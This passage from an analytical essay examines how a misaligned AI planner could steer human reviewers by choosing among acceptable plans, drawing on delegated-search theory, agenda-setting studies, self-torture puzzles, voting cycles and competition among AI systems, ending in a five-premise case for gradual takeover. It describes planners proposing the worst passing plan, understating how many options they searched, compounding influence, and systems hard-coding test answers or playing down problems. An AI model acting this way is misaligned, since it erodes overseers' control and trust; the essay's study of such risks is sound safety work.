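If the planner's goals are unrelated to the reviewer's, its favourite among the passing plans is, for the reviewer, a random one of them. At least one plan passes with probability 1 − θ¹⁰, and a random plan between θ and 1 is worth (1 + θ)/2 on average. The reviewer therefore gets

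(1 − θ¹⁰)(1 + θ)/2.

This is highest when θ is about 0.725. The reviewer then averages 0.828, 9 per cent less than it would get by searching alone.

A hostile planner might always propose the passing plan that is worst for the reviewer. Its proposal is worth more than some level t above θ only if no candidate lies between θ and t and at least one lies above t, which has probability (1 − t + θ)¹⁰ − θ¹⁰. Adding up these chances over all values of t, along with the chance that anything passes at all, gives an average of

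θ − θ¹⁰ + (1 − θ¹¹)/11.

The best minimum is now about 0.768, and the reviewer averages 0.783, a loss of 14 per cent.

A planner that writes its own plans could do more damage than one that only draws them, because it could take any plan that passes and make it worse until it barely meets the minimum. The reviewer then gets θ whenever a plan passes, which averages θ(1 − θ¹⁰). The best minimum, about 0.787, gives an average of 0.715, a loss of 21 per cent.

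| Planner's behaviour | Reviewer's average with no minimum | Best minimum | Reviewer's average with that minimum | Loss compared with searching alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has unrelated goals | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.828 | 9% |
| Proposes the worst passing plan | 0.09 | 0.768 | 0.783 | 14% |
| Waters a passing plan down to the minimum | 0 | 0.787 | 0.715 | 21% |

The reviewer doesn't have to know which kind of planner it faces. If it sets the minimum at 0.787, it averages at least 0.715 against each of the three planners. Against the one with unrelated goals it averages about 0.81, only slightly less than it would get with a minimum chosen for that planner. The general proof's minimum of 0.933 would be a poor choice here, because the reviewer would end up with nothing half the time and would average only 0.483 against the planner with unrelated goals.

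A high minimum also leaves the planner fewer plans to choose from, which limits how far it can favour features that the reviewer doesn't score. With a minimum of 0.725, an average of 2.75 of the ten candidates pass. The effect is much larger when the planner has searched widely. If a planner with unrelated goals has a million candidates, the best minimum lets through only about 14 or 15 on average, which cuts the planner's choice from about 20 bits to about 4.

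However, that minimum would be about 0.999986, and no reviewer can score a plan for a power grid that finely. A reviewer that can measure value only to within one per cent might have to accept any plan above 0.99. About 10,000 of the million candidates would then pass, leaving the planner about 13 bits of choice.

### What the reviewer has to measure

These guarantees protect only what the reviewer includes in x. In the grid example, the ten plans are nearly equal in cost and outages. If x covers nothing else, the planner can hardly make the region worse off by that measure, and no minimum on x would stop it from choosing plan 10. If the region also cares about keeping its control room, x has to include that too.

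A reviewer who cannot check the proposed plan's value is in a much weaker position. Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024), in *Simple Delegated Choice*, study a principal who can only rule whole options in or out beforehand. Suppose each of ten options has a one in ten chance of being worth 1 to the reviewer and is otherwise worth nothing. The planner's own preferences among the ten are so strong that the options' value to the reviewer never changes its ranking. It always picks its favourite among the permitted options, so the reviewer averages 0.1 whichever options it permits. A reviewer who could see the values would average 0.65. The gap widens as the number of options grows, so the reviewer is not guaranteed any fixed share of what it would get if it could see the values.

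Khodabakhsh and colleagues find that a simple rule works fairly well by a lower standard, comparison with the best possible menu. If the options' values are independent and the reviewer knows how strongly the planner is biased towards each option, the reviewer can get at least a third of what the best menu would give it by excluding every option above some level of bias. A firm that lets a machine's operator choose the replacement can do this with a price cap. But the best menu may itself be poor, as in the example with ten options. And if the planner has an alternative of uncertain value that the reviewer cannot forbid, such a rule no longer guarantees any fixed share of what the best menu would give.

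Many real reviews fall between these cases, because the reviewer can check a plan's totals but not its parts. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, model an AI system that decides which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient is worth +1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer cannot tell whether the AI is aligned and cannot verify its individual decisions, but can fix the share of patients treated.

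Suppose a treatment would help half of a group and harm the other half, and the designer sets a quota of half. In the best case, the AI can tell from its data which patients would benefit. An aligned AI treats those patients, and the average outcome is +0.5 per person. A misaligned AI with equally good data treats the patients who would be harmed, and the average is −0.5. Both meet the quota. Filling the quota at random would average zero, so the AI's choice of patients accounts for the whole result in both cases.

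A smaller quota reduces the harm and the benefit equally. If the AI may treat only a quarter of the group, the best-case and worst-case results become +0.25 and −0.25. Fudenberg and Liang prove that when nothing restricts the AI's information, the best available trade-off always adds a unit of loss in the worst case for each unit of gain in the best case. They therefore warn against relying on such limits alone.

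The misaligned AI's results show how much weaker a check on the total is than a check on each choice. A quota rules out allocations of the wrong size, but a misaligned AI can choose freely among those of the right size, including the one that harms everyone it treats. If the designer could check every patient and refuse the harmful treatments, the worst the AI could do would be to treat nobody, and the result would be zero. If the quota also applied, the AI would have to treat everyone who benefits, and the result would be the full +0.5. The misaligned AI's results do not show how dangerous residual steering is, because each harmful treatment is an outright bad plan.

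Restricting what the AI knows can improve the trade-off. In one of Fudenberg and Liang's examples, the treatment helps four patients in nine. With unrestricted data and a quota of four-ninths, the results range from +4/9 to −4/9. The designer instead lowers the quota to one-sixth and restricts the data. The data may still identify patients who are sure to benefit, but at least a third of the patients in any group it identifies would benefit. An aligned AI can then achieve +1/6, while a misaligned one can do no worse than −1/18, so the possible gain is three times the possible loss. A reviewer of plans could similarly try withholding information that the planner would need mainly to favour a particular supplier. This would be harder than in the medical case, since a planner needs to know a good deal about suppliers to write a good plan.

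### How widely the planner searched

The reviewer can set the right minimum only if it knows how many candidates the planner considered. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing this number matters more than knowing what the planner gets out of its proposal. The number is easier to estimate when the planner is a company with a known budget for the work, but a reviewer may have trouble counting the plans an AI system considered and never wrote down.

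A misaligned planner has a reason to understate how many candidates it considered. Suppose it claims two but considered 1,000, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 as before. The reviewer sets the minimum at about 0.414, which is best against a hostile planner with two candidates. The planner almost certainly has a plan just above that, so the reviewer gets about 0.415, while the best of the thousand would be worth 0.999. The 0.415 is less than half the benchmark, so the guarantee fails.

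Guessing too high is also a problem. If the reviewer cautiously assumes 1,000 candidates, it sets the minimum at about 0.993. A planner that has only ten will then have none that meets the minimum 93 per cent of the time, so the reviewer may reject an honest planner that did its best.

The guarantee also depends on the timing of the search. In the original model, the planner has all its candidates before it proposes one. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) considers an agent who meets the options one at a time and must propose or discard each before seeing the next, like a financial adviser whose investment offers expire quickly. In that setting, the guaranteed share falls from a half to something on the order of 1/n.

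They prove this with a case in which each option has a 1 in n chance of being worth 1 to the principal and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent's own gains vary so much between options that it nearly always does better by waiting, so it discards options that would have suited the principal. The principal can make the agent choose sooner by refusing late options, but some of those would have been good too. The loss is much smaller when the two sides' interests are closer. If neither side values an option at more than β times its value to the other, the guaranteed share shrinks only in proportion to 1/log β, however many options there are.

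Most AI planners can probably keep their old drafts and compare them at the end, in which case this result doesn't apply. It would apply to a planner that buys equipment or signs contracts as offers come up.

### When the reviewer cannot afford to reject

A minimum works only if the reviewer will enforce it. Suppose the reviewer has set the minimum at 0.725 and the planner submits a plan worth 0.70, saying it has nothing better. Rejecting the plan leaves the reviewer with zero, so it is tempted to accept. If the planner expects that, the minimum has no effect, and the ten-candidate results are the same as with no minimum, 0.50 for a planner with unrelated goals and 0.09 for one that proposes the worst plan. The guarantees all assume that the reviewer commits to its rule in advance, and Braun and colleagues note that a principal who does so can end up far better off than one who decides only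 after seeing each proposal.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows how much a proposer can gain when voters cannot commit in this way. The *agenda setter* is an official or committee that proposes a public budget, and voters can only accept it or fall back on an amount fixed by law. The setter wants the largest budget it can get. Romer and Rosenthal do not assume bad faith. They observe that a school superintendent may sincerely believe that more spending is good for the community.

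A single voter has an ideal budget of 50 and minds overspending as much as underspending. If the fallback is 0, the voter will accept any budget up to 100, because 100 and 0 are equally far from 50, so the setter proposes 100. In general, the setter can get 100 minus the fallback, which is 80 with a fallback of 20 and 60 with a fallback of 40. Once the fallback reaches 50, the setter can't get more than the fallback.

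The voter knows everything about the budget of 100 and approves it willingly, so it is an acceptable plan, yet the setter has taken the entire benefit of having a budget. A voter who could commit to rejecting anything above 50 would have got their ideal amount. Romer and Rosenthal also point out that, oddly, voters can be better off if the setter may levy some tax without asking them, because the schools or roads then have some money even after a "no" vote, and the setter's threat is much weaker.

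Oregon's school districts offered a good test because their fallback budgets varied widely and the officials who proposed the budgets could not change these fallbacks. A district's fallback was the amount it could raise without a vote, which depended on its spending in 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year. In many districts this was too low to run the schools, and in some a failed vote closed them for months.

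In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) analysed 111 Oregon districts that voted on school budgets in 1971. Their statistical estimates of proposals and votes support the agenda-setter model. Earlier studies they summarise found that taking the fallback into account explained spending significantly better than assuming that districts spend what the median voter wants. Those studies also found that the officials' threat was particularly strong where the fallback would not keep the schools open.

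The officials did not have complete control, since voters in 42 of the 111 districts rejected the first proposal and four districts needed four votes to pass a budget. Voters also seemed largely unaware of the state aid their schools received, so they thought the fallback was lower than it was and approved more spending than they otherwise would have. That part of the extra spending is not residual steering, because better-informed voters might have rejected those budgets.

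A later change in the law provides more direct evidence that the fallback matters. The fallback in Oregon had often been zero or very low, but from 1987 to 1990 the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. But not every official pushes for as much spending as possible. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 school districts in New York in 1975–76 and found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted.

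These studies are about people proposing school budgets and don't measure what an AI planner would do, but they suggest that a reviewer can gain a lot by improving what happens when it rejects a plan. A region with a working grid and its own engineers can turn down plan 10 and ask again next year. If the old grid is failing and the region has no other planner, it may have to accept nearly any plan that keeps the power on.

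### Why one decision is easier to protect

The delegated-search guarantee covers one decision at a time. That is enough for a series of decisions only if earlier choices leave later candidates and fallbacks unchanged. In that case, a reviewer who loses 9 per cent on each of a hundred tasks loses 9 per cent overall, because the losses do not compound.

Plan 10 shows how that condition can fail. Before the region approves the plan, its fallback is a grid that its own crews can run. Once the crews have lost the skills to run it, rejecting the next maintenance contract would be much more dangerous. By Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, the region would then accept terms it could once have refused.

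## Whether a series of acceptable choices can end in an unacceptable result

If a reviewer approves only plans that improve on the present state, and its preferences are consistent, complete and stable, it can approve any number of plans without ending up worse off than at the start. Preferences are consistent if a reviewer that prefers B to A and C to B also prefers C to A, complete if it can compare any two states, and stable if they don't change during the series. A state here is the whole condition of the region, including everything that earlier plans have left behind.

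To prove this, let s₀ be the starting state and s₁, s₂, …, sₙ the states after each approval. The reviewer prefers s₁ to s₀ and s₂ to s₁, so by consistency it prefers s₂ to s₀. Repeating the argument for each later approval shows that it prefers sₙ to s₀.

If a gradual takeover would leave the reviewer in a state it likes less than the one it started from, at least one step must make things worse by the reviewer's own preferences. A reviewer who refused every such step would block the takeover, however clever the planner and however long the series. But this guarantee depends entirely on the reviewer's preferences. A region that doesn't care who runs its services could give up all control of them and still count every step as an improvement.

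The guarantee also allows very poor results. Suppose the present state is worth 50 to the reviewer and the best series of plans would raise that to 100. A planner could propose twenty plans that each add 0.1, and the reviewer would approve them all and finish at 52. The guarantee does not cover a reviewer who approves anything that meets a fixed minimum. If the present state is worth 90 and the minimum is 80, that reviewer would approve a plan that lowers the value to 80.

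The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes how a series of choices can serve a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. This can happen when reviewers overlook small losses, judge each plan in isolation, decide as a group, or approve plans that change their preferences or the alternatives open to them.

### Losses too small to notice

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a person wearing a device that passes a constant electric current through the body. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, call her Alice. Alice's device has a dial numbered from 0 to 1,000. Once a week she may turn it up one notch and collect $10,000, but she can never turn it back. She feels no difference between neighbouring notches, so each turn looks like free money.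 As White (2017) describes the case, by the last notch she is in so much pain that she would return all $10 million to have the device switched off.

Alice prefers notch 1 to notch 0, notch 2 to notch 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet she prefers 0 to 1,000. Her preferences are circular, so the guarantee does not apply to her. Quinn thought that most people resemble her in some way. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes his examples, which include one more bite of food, puff of a cigarette or pleasant moment of idleness. Quinn argued that a reasonable strategy made in advance remains binding if it correctly anticipated what would happen, so by his account Alice should choose a stopping point and keep to it, even though the next notch will look attractive when she gets there.

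Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the puzzle as Quinn states it is contradictory. If Alice feels no discomfort at notch 0, and every notch feels exactly like the one before, she must feel no discomfort at notch 1,000 either. They suggest that she record how she feels at each notch many times. She might report slight discomfort 18 per cent of the time at notch 10 and 19 per cent of the time at notch 11. She then has to decide whether an extra percentage point of slight discomfort, for the rest of her life, is worth $10,000. If harms and benefits can be added up, and the pain of the whole series outweighs the money, the answer must be no at some notch, because the pain added by the average notch outweighs the $10,000.

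In the remaining version, Alice knows that each notch hurts slightly more but ignores the difference because it is so small. Voorhoeve and Binmore describe this as a common shortcut, in which people ignore the dimensions on which two options are similar and choose based on the others. They report that the psychologist Amos Tversky used it to get experimental subjects to make circular choices. He gave them a sequence of options in which each differed from the next only slightly on the most important dimension but significantly on another. The subjects ignored the most important dimension when they compared neighbouring options, but based their choice on it when they compared the first option with the last. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that rational people would revise such preferences once they saw the consequences.

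Tenenbaum and Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that Alice may not have made a mistake, because she may care only about how she feels now, and not about how often she would use one description or another. They also give a case where the risk is fully known. Suppose each cigarette has the same small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. The smoker then faces an identical trade-off every time and has no reason to stop at one cigarette rather than another, although a lifetime of smoking makes cancer nearly certain. They think the solution lies in how people should pursue projects that have no definite moment of completion. Elson argues in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* that this solution fails both for most such projects and for the self-torturer. *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure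 of Procrastination* (2010) goes further than Quinn's other defenders and denies that it is irrational to have circular preferences or to act on them.

Whether or not circular preferences are rational, a reviewer who has them loses the guarantee. Suppose a region's staff could run its essential services for 60 days without outside help. A planner submits a series of plans that each save a million dollars and shorten that time by half a day. The planner discloses the loss each time, and the region considers half a day negligible. After a hundred plans, the region has saved 100 million dollars, but its staff can run the services alone for only 10 days. The region might well have refused a single plan that made the same exchange.

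As a simple precaution, the reviewer can compare each proposed state with the starting state as well as the present one, and approve it only if it prefers the proposal to both. This guarantees that the reviewer prefers the last state it approves to the starting state, even if its preferences are circular. But the planner can still continue until the region is barely better off than at the start.

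### When the reviewer judges each plan in isolation

A feature that is harmless in any one plan can be harmful when every plan has it. Suppose a region is reviewing plans for its grid, water supply, hospitals and telephones. Each plan needs control software, and ten suppliers offer equally good products. In any year, each supplier's software has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that stops every service running on it, and the suppliers' faults are independent.

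If the four services use four different suppliers, the chance that all of them stop in the same year is 1 in 100 million. If each service's supplier is chosen at random, the chance is about 1 in 60,000, mostly because all four services occasionally end up with only one or two suppliers. If the planner always picks the same supplier, it is 1 in 100. Each service has a 1 per cent chance of stopping whichever supplier it uses, so a reviewer who checks only the reliability of each plan has no reason to object to any of them.

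A reviewer that compares whole states would notice the problem, because when it assessed the water plan it would see that the grid already depended on the same supplier. The shared risk even counts as a direct effect of the water plan under the definition used so far, since it needs no further decision once the earlier system is in place. The idealised reviewer therefore makes this mistake only if the plans arrive together and it judges each against the region as it was before any of them. Real review offices could make it more often, particularly if different offices handle the grid and the hospitals.

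Suppose either of two plans alone is worth +1 to the region, but both together are worth −5. Two offices that each compare one plan with the original state will approve both. An office that has already approved the first plan will see that the second would take the region from +1 to −5, and refuse it.

### When the reviewer is a group

A group can have circular preferences even if every member's preferences are consistent. Suppose a three-member review board chooses by majority among four policies, w, x, y and z, and z is in force. The rankings below come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), with a planner as the agenda setter.

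| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | w | x | y | z |
| Member 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Member 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Member 3 | y | z | w | x |

The board starts with policy z. The planner first proposes y, which members 2 and 3 prefer to z. It then proposes x, which members 1 and 2 prefer to y. Finally it proposes w, which members 1 and 3 prefer to x. Each vote passes two to one, and the board ends with w, which all three members like less than z.

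In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that such paths normally exist when policies vary in two or more dimensions, such as cost and local control. In the model, each member has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. Unless some point beats or ties every other, which almost never happens, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore reach nearly any outcome, including ones that every member thinks are worse than some alternative.

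The result assumes that the setter knows every member's preferences and that members vote for whichever option they prefer, without looking ahead. It also doesn't limit the number of votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, show how much the number of votes matters. They measure the board's disagreement by its *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is one with no more than half the members' ideal points on either side. If the yolk's radius is r, each vote can move policy at most 2r further from its centre, so k votes can move it at most 2kr. They expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of members' views, so reaching an extreme policy would usually take an impractical number of votes.

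Paths that approach this limit also swing from one side of the space to the other. If a rule keeps every proposal close to the present policy, moving outwards becomes much harder. In one of Feld and colleagues' examples, r is 1 and no proposal may differ from the present policy by more than 6. This rule reduces the furthest a vote can move policy outwards from 2 to less than 0.6 when policy is already 10 from the centre, and to about 0.2 when it is 30 from the centre. Small steps thus protect a divided board from majority cycles, but they also suit a planner whose reviewer ignores small losses.

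Ali and colleagues show that foresight often does not protect the board. In their model, an odd number of voters and an agenda setter without a vote go through a fixed number of rounds. In each round the setter proposes a policy, and a majority decides whether it replaces the current default. Only the policy that remains after the last round takes effect. The setter can adapt each proposal to the earlier votes but cannot commit to later proposals. Everyone foresees how the others will act.

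The planner in the example still gets w if it has three rounds. Working backwards shows why:

- With one round left and z still in force, the planner would propose y, the only policy that can beat z. Members 2 and 3 would approve it.
- With two rounds left, rejecting a proposal therefore leads to y. If the planner proposes y at this stage, approval leads to x in the last round, and members 1 and 2 prefer x to y.
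- With three rounds left, rejection therefore leads to x, while approving y leads to w. Members 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they approve y.

All three members would rather keep z, but they would have to reject every proposal to do so, and members 2 and 3 would accept the proposal in the last round.

Ali and colleagues call a choice problem *manipulable* if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer to it. Their theorem for a finite list of policies assumes that nobody is indifferent between any two policies and that the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. Under these assumptions, the setter gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, from every starting policy, if and only if the problem is manipulable. In an equilibrium here, nobody could gain by changing their strategy at any stage,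 and each member votes as if their own vote were decisive.

Many problems meet the manipulability condition. If policies vary in three or more dimensions and members prefer policies closer to their ideal points, almost every arrangement of ideal points meets it, even one where the members largely agree with each other and the setter's ideal is far away. Problems of dividing money also meet it, because the setter can take from one member and share the proceeds with the rest. For these problems, three rounds are enough under any rule that requires no more than a two-thirds majority. But the condition can easily fail when the list of policies is short.

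Much of this carries over to a review board that decides by majority, if one planner makes all the proposals, knows what the members want and can keep revising the same policy until a deadline. Next year's budget for the region's services would be an example. It carries over less well to a board that approves separate projects and sees each one built, since the members in the model care only about the policy that survives the last vote. The deadline also matters because in a version without one, which Ali and colleagues take from earlier work, the planner in the example can get from z to y but no further. A majority prefers y to w, and that majority rejects x because it foresees that x would lead to w.

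A board can protect itself by changing its rules. If every member has a veto, each can keep z, and the improvement-only guarantee covers each of them separately. A final vote between the surviving proposal and the original policy also helps. Feld and colleagues note that parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally requires this vote, and that the setter then cannot get any policy that loses to the original. In the example, the final vote rules out both w and x.

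The theorem gives the planner no such power over one consistent reviewer. The reviewer prefers no policy to its own favourite, so the problem is manipulable only if the planner has the same favourite. A long series of offers on the same question also gets the planner no more than the single take-it-or-leave-it offer of Romer and Rosenthal's agenda setter. The planner's best first offer is the policy it likes most among those the reviewer prefers to the present one. The reviewer would already have accepted any later successful offer in the first round, so the planner can't like that offer better than its first.

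But a single person may not be consistent. Feld and Grofman (1990) suggest in *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* that people sometimes choose as if several viewpoints were taking a majority vote. Suppose an official scores plans on cost, reliability and local control, and approves any plan that improves two of the three scores. One plan raises the first two scores by 1 and lowers the third by 3. The next two plans do the same with the scores rotated, so that each score falls once. After these three approvals, every score is 1 lower, and after thirty approvals in the same pattern, every score is 10 lower.

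Feld and Grofman expect such circles to be limited in practice. In their model, a person who votes internally among several ideal points has a small central region like a board's yolk. The person always prefers the option nearer the region's centre if the two options' distances from it differ by more than twice the region's radius. The official with three scores has no such centre, because more is always better on every score. Weighting the scores and adding them up would make the official's choices consistent again.

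### When approvals change the reviewer or its alternatives

The proof assumes that rejecting a plan leaves the reviewer's situation unchanged. A plan that expires can break that assumption. Suppose the present grid is worth 50 a year to the region and plan 10 is worth 60, so the region approves plan 10. Ten years later the maintenance contract ends, and the region's own crews no longer know how to run the grid. Without a new contract, the grid would be worth 10. The company offers a contract that would make it worth 20, and the region accepts. The region chose the better option both times, but it now gets 20 a year instead of the original 50.

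The region could have foreseen that plan 10 would reduce its fallback from 50 to 10, but not that the next offer would be worth only 20. If several companies had competed for the renewal, the offer might have stayed close to 60. To avoid this outcome, a reviewer therefore has to account for the value of its fallback when it approves the first contract, before anyone has proposed the second.

Approvals can also change what the reviewer wants. Suppose the region measures local control in points and at first values each point at $1 million. It approves a plan that gives up 10 points for $12 million. People get used to having less control, and the value of a point falls to $0.8 million, so the region approves a second plan that gives up another 10 points for $9 million. The value falls again, to $0.6 million, and the region approves a third plan that gives up 10 more points for $7 million. It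 has received $28 million for 30 points, which is a loss of $2 million by its original values and a gain of $10 million by its values at the time of the third plan, because the points were worth $30 million at first and $18 million by then.

The region would have refused the second plan if its preferences had stayed the same. Whether the result is unacceptable depends on which preferences should count, and that can't be settled by arithmetic. People's values change for ordinary reasons, and they would endorse some of those changes on reflection. The case is more troubling if the planner chose the first plan because it expected the change, since the region's later approval then results partly from the planner's choice.

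### How a planner's gains accumulate

Even if the reviewer never ends up worse off, a planner's own gains can build up over a series of decisions. If the planner has ten acceptable plans at each of 20 decisions, it can choose among 10²⁰ sequences, or about 66 bits of choice. This assumes that ten plans are available each time, whatever the reviewer approved before, and it counts two sequences as different if they differ at even one decision. The small size of each acceptable set therefore does not show that steering is negligible, unless the planner makes only a few decisions.

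The extra bits let the planner produce patterns that random choice almost never would. Suppose a planner awards 20 contracts, and one in ten of the acceptable plans for each contract uses a certain supplier. With random choices, the supplier would win all 20 contracts once in 10²⁰ series, and ten or more about once in 140,000. A planner that favours the supplier can give it all 20 every time. But this may not matter much if the contracts are small and easy to cancel.

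If a planner's gains add up across decisions, always proposing its favourite of ten plans earns it an average of 1.54σ more per decision than choosing at random, where σ is the standard deviation of its gains. Over 1,000 decisions, that comes to about 1,539σ. Under random choice, the total would have a standard deviation of only about 32σ, because the standard deviation of a sum of independent gains grows with the square root of the number of decisions. The calculation assumes that the gains are normally distributed, that σ is the same each time, that the decisions are independent and that the planner can tell exactly which plan gives it the largest gain. The planner can produce this shift without any long-term scheme, as long as its preferences stay the same. Even if its forecasts had a correlation of just 0.1 with its true gains, the total would shift by about 154σ, nearly five times the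 standard deviation under random choice.

A shift can be very large compared with random variation and still be a small share of the total. In the earlier example of a building project that pays a favoured supplier 10 million dollars on average, choosing among ten plans got the supplier about 77,000 dollars extra. Over 1,000 such projects, the supplier would get 77 million dollars extra on 10 billion, which is still 0.77 per cent. But the total would now be nearly 49 standard deviations from what chance would produce. An auditor who knew what the other acceptable plans would have paid could hardly miss that, although the extra on any one project would look like ordinary variation.

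Gains add up faster when they compound, because each gain increases the next. A planner whose position grows by 2 per cent with each decision has about 52 times its original position after 200 decisions (1.02²⁰⁰ ≈ 52). If each gain were 2 per cent of the original position, it would have 5 times its original position. The larger figure assumes that the position keeps growing at the same rate, that no decision goes against the planner and that nobody takes back any of the gains. If half of the 200 decisions reduced the position by 2 per cent instead, the planner would end about 4 per cent below where it began.

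The result is also sensitive to the rate. At 1 per cent per decision, the position grows to about 7 times its original size. If every acceptable plan added some automation, so that random choices among them would have produced that growth anyway, then steering that raises the rate to 2 per cent accounts for only another factor of about 7. The rest comes from what the reviewer finds acceptable.

Most positions also have an upper limit. A company that maintains 1 per cent of a region's systems cannot multiply its share by 52 twice, because the result would exceed 100 per cent. If each decision instead raises the ratio of its share to everyone else's by 2 per cent, it will have about 35 per cent after 200 decisions, and its share will grow more slowly as it approaches 100 per cent.

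## The argument that steering alone is enough for a gradual takeover

Small gains can add up to a large total over many decisions, but a large total is not yet a takeover. To get from one to the other, the argument needs five premises:

1. One planner, or several planners that share its goals, handles many important decisions.
2. The planner's goals stay the same from one decision to the next.
3. Acceptable plans differ in how much future influence they give the planner.
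4. The planner keeps what it gains, and each gain makes later ones larger.
5. Reviewers do not notice that the planner's choices lean one way, or do not correct it.

If all five premises hold for long enough, people could lose the ability to take back control without ever approving an outright bad plan. Most of the premises can be partly true, so the useful question is how much of the planner's gain remains after each objection. The benchmark is a planner that always proposes its favourite of ten acceptable plans. Over 1,000 decisions it gains about 1,539σ, compared with random variation of about 32σ.

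### Competition between planners

People can limit how many decisions each planner makes by using several planners with different training, as Drexler proposes. Suppose ten planners with unrelated goals each handle 100 of the 1,000 decisions. Each gains about 154σ towards its own goals, a tenth of what one planner would gain by making all 1,000, and the ten gains are in different directions.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, go further and prove that competition among misaligned AI systems can serve a user about as well as a perfectly aligned system would. Their condition concerns utility functions, which give each outcome a number for how much someone values it. The user's utility function must lie in or near the *convex hull* of the systems' utility functions, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. In symbols, there must be non-negative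 weights wᵢ and a constant c such that, for every action a and every state of the world y,

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is the utility of system i, and ε is the largest error. No single system has to be close to the user.

In their example, a doctor consults several AI systems. Each system favours good treatment but also one company's drugs. Since every drug has only one manufacturer, one company's gain is another's loss, and the biases cancel in the average.

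In one version of Collina and colleagues' model, each provider fixes its system's behaviour in advance, and the user tests all the systems and then uses only the best. They prove that in any equilibrium, where no provider gains by changing its own system, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned system.

To see why, suppose the user did worse than that. Any provider could then make its system behave as an aligned one would, and the user would switch to it. Since no provider gains by doing so, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the aligned one. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore at least as high for the present outcome. But that average matches the user's utility to within ε, apart from a constant, so the present outcome can't be more than 2ε worse for the user.

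The experiments test whether a weighted average of several systems' ratings can match a user's ratings better than any one system's can. The researchers had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under a prompt that stood in for the user, then under 100 rewordings of that prompt that stood in for misaligned systems. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less error than the best single rewording. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real people, it had about 71 per cent less error than the best single system. The weights mattered, because a simple average of all 100 did worse on films than the best single system.

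A hundred rewordings of one prompt are a poor substitute for rival companies' planners, because they differ in phrasing but hardly at all in training. A third test, somewhat closer to a real market, compared the survey answers of individual Americans with those of nine language models. A weighted combination of the models again fitted people better than any single model did. None of these tests measured how the models would choose among plans.

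Collina and colleagues also show how the convex-hull condition could arise. If developers all aim at the user's utility but make independent errors, those errors tend to cancel. By the paper's formula, with ten possible actions and ten states of the world, 415 systems are enough to bring the simple average of their utilities within 0.1 of the user's, on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95 per cent probability.

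Shared training undermines this because it makes the errors alike. Suppose every system overvalues automation by 0.2, perhaps because they all learned from similar data. Any weighted average of their valuations is then also too high by 0.2, however many systems are added. In the doctor's case, competition would cancel each system's preference for one company's drugs, but not a preference for drugs over exercise that all the companies shared. Similarly, rival planners could disagree about which supplier should maintain the grid while all preferring that the region close its control room.

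Like the delegated-search guarantee, the theorem protects only what the user takes into account. If a region compares planners on cost and outages, they have no reason to compete on local control. Collina and colleagues also acknowledge that the model assumes users make the best possible use of the systems and providers reach an equilibrium of a very complex game. Competition therefore probably does a lot to limit a planner's private interests, such as a favoured supplier, but much less to limit a leaning that most planners share.

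### Whether a planner's goals stay the same

A planner's goals don't have to be very stable for its bias to matter. If it favours a supplier in half of its decisions and works against that supplier in the other half, its gains cancel on average. But if it favours the supplier 60 per cent of the time and opposes it 40 per cent, it still gains about 308σ over 1,000 decisions, nearly ten times the random variation.

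Current systems may not have the kind of goals this argument requires. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes their misalignment as still somewhat incoherent, and increasingly centred on doing well in training and evaluations. For example, systems hard-code answers to particular test cases or play down problems in their work. A planner with that motive would tend to propose whichever acceptable plan its reviewer will rate highest, which is often the plan the reviewer wants. Redwood Research still considers the motive a serious concern and describes ways it might lead to human disempowerment. Steering might contribute through decisions that affect how people score the planner, such as how much money to give the office that reviews it.

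Asking a language model questions with no right answer gives a rough idea of whether it consistently favours some equally good options over others. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked models for their favourite animal. Their paper follows up a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues on *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a preference to another through data that seem unrelated to it.

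The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves wolves and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. Before training, 8.9 per cent of the answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, in the best case with the student's standard instructions, 50.4 per cent did.

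Those instructions identified the student as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba Cloud. When the researchers removed them for the test, it mentioned wolves in only 12.9 per cent of its answers. Another student, trained under instructions that identified it as ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under those instructions and in 0.9 per cent under the Qwen ones.

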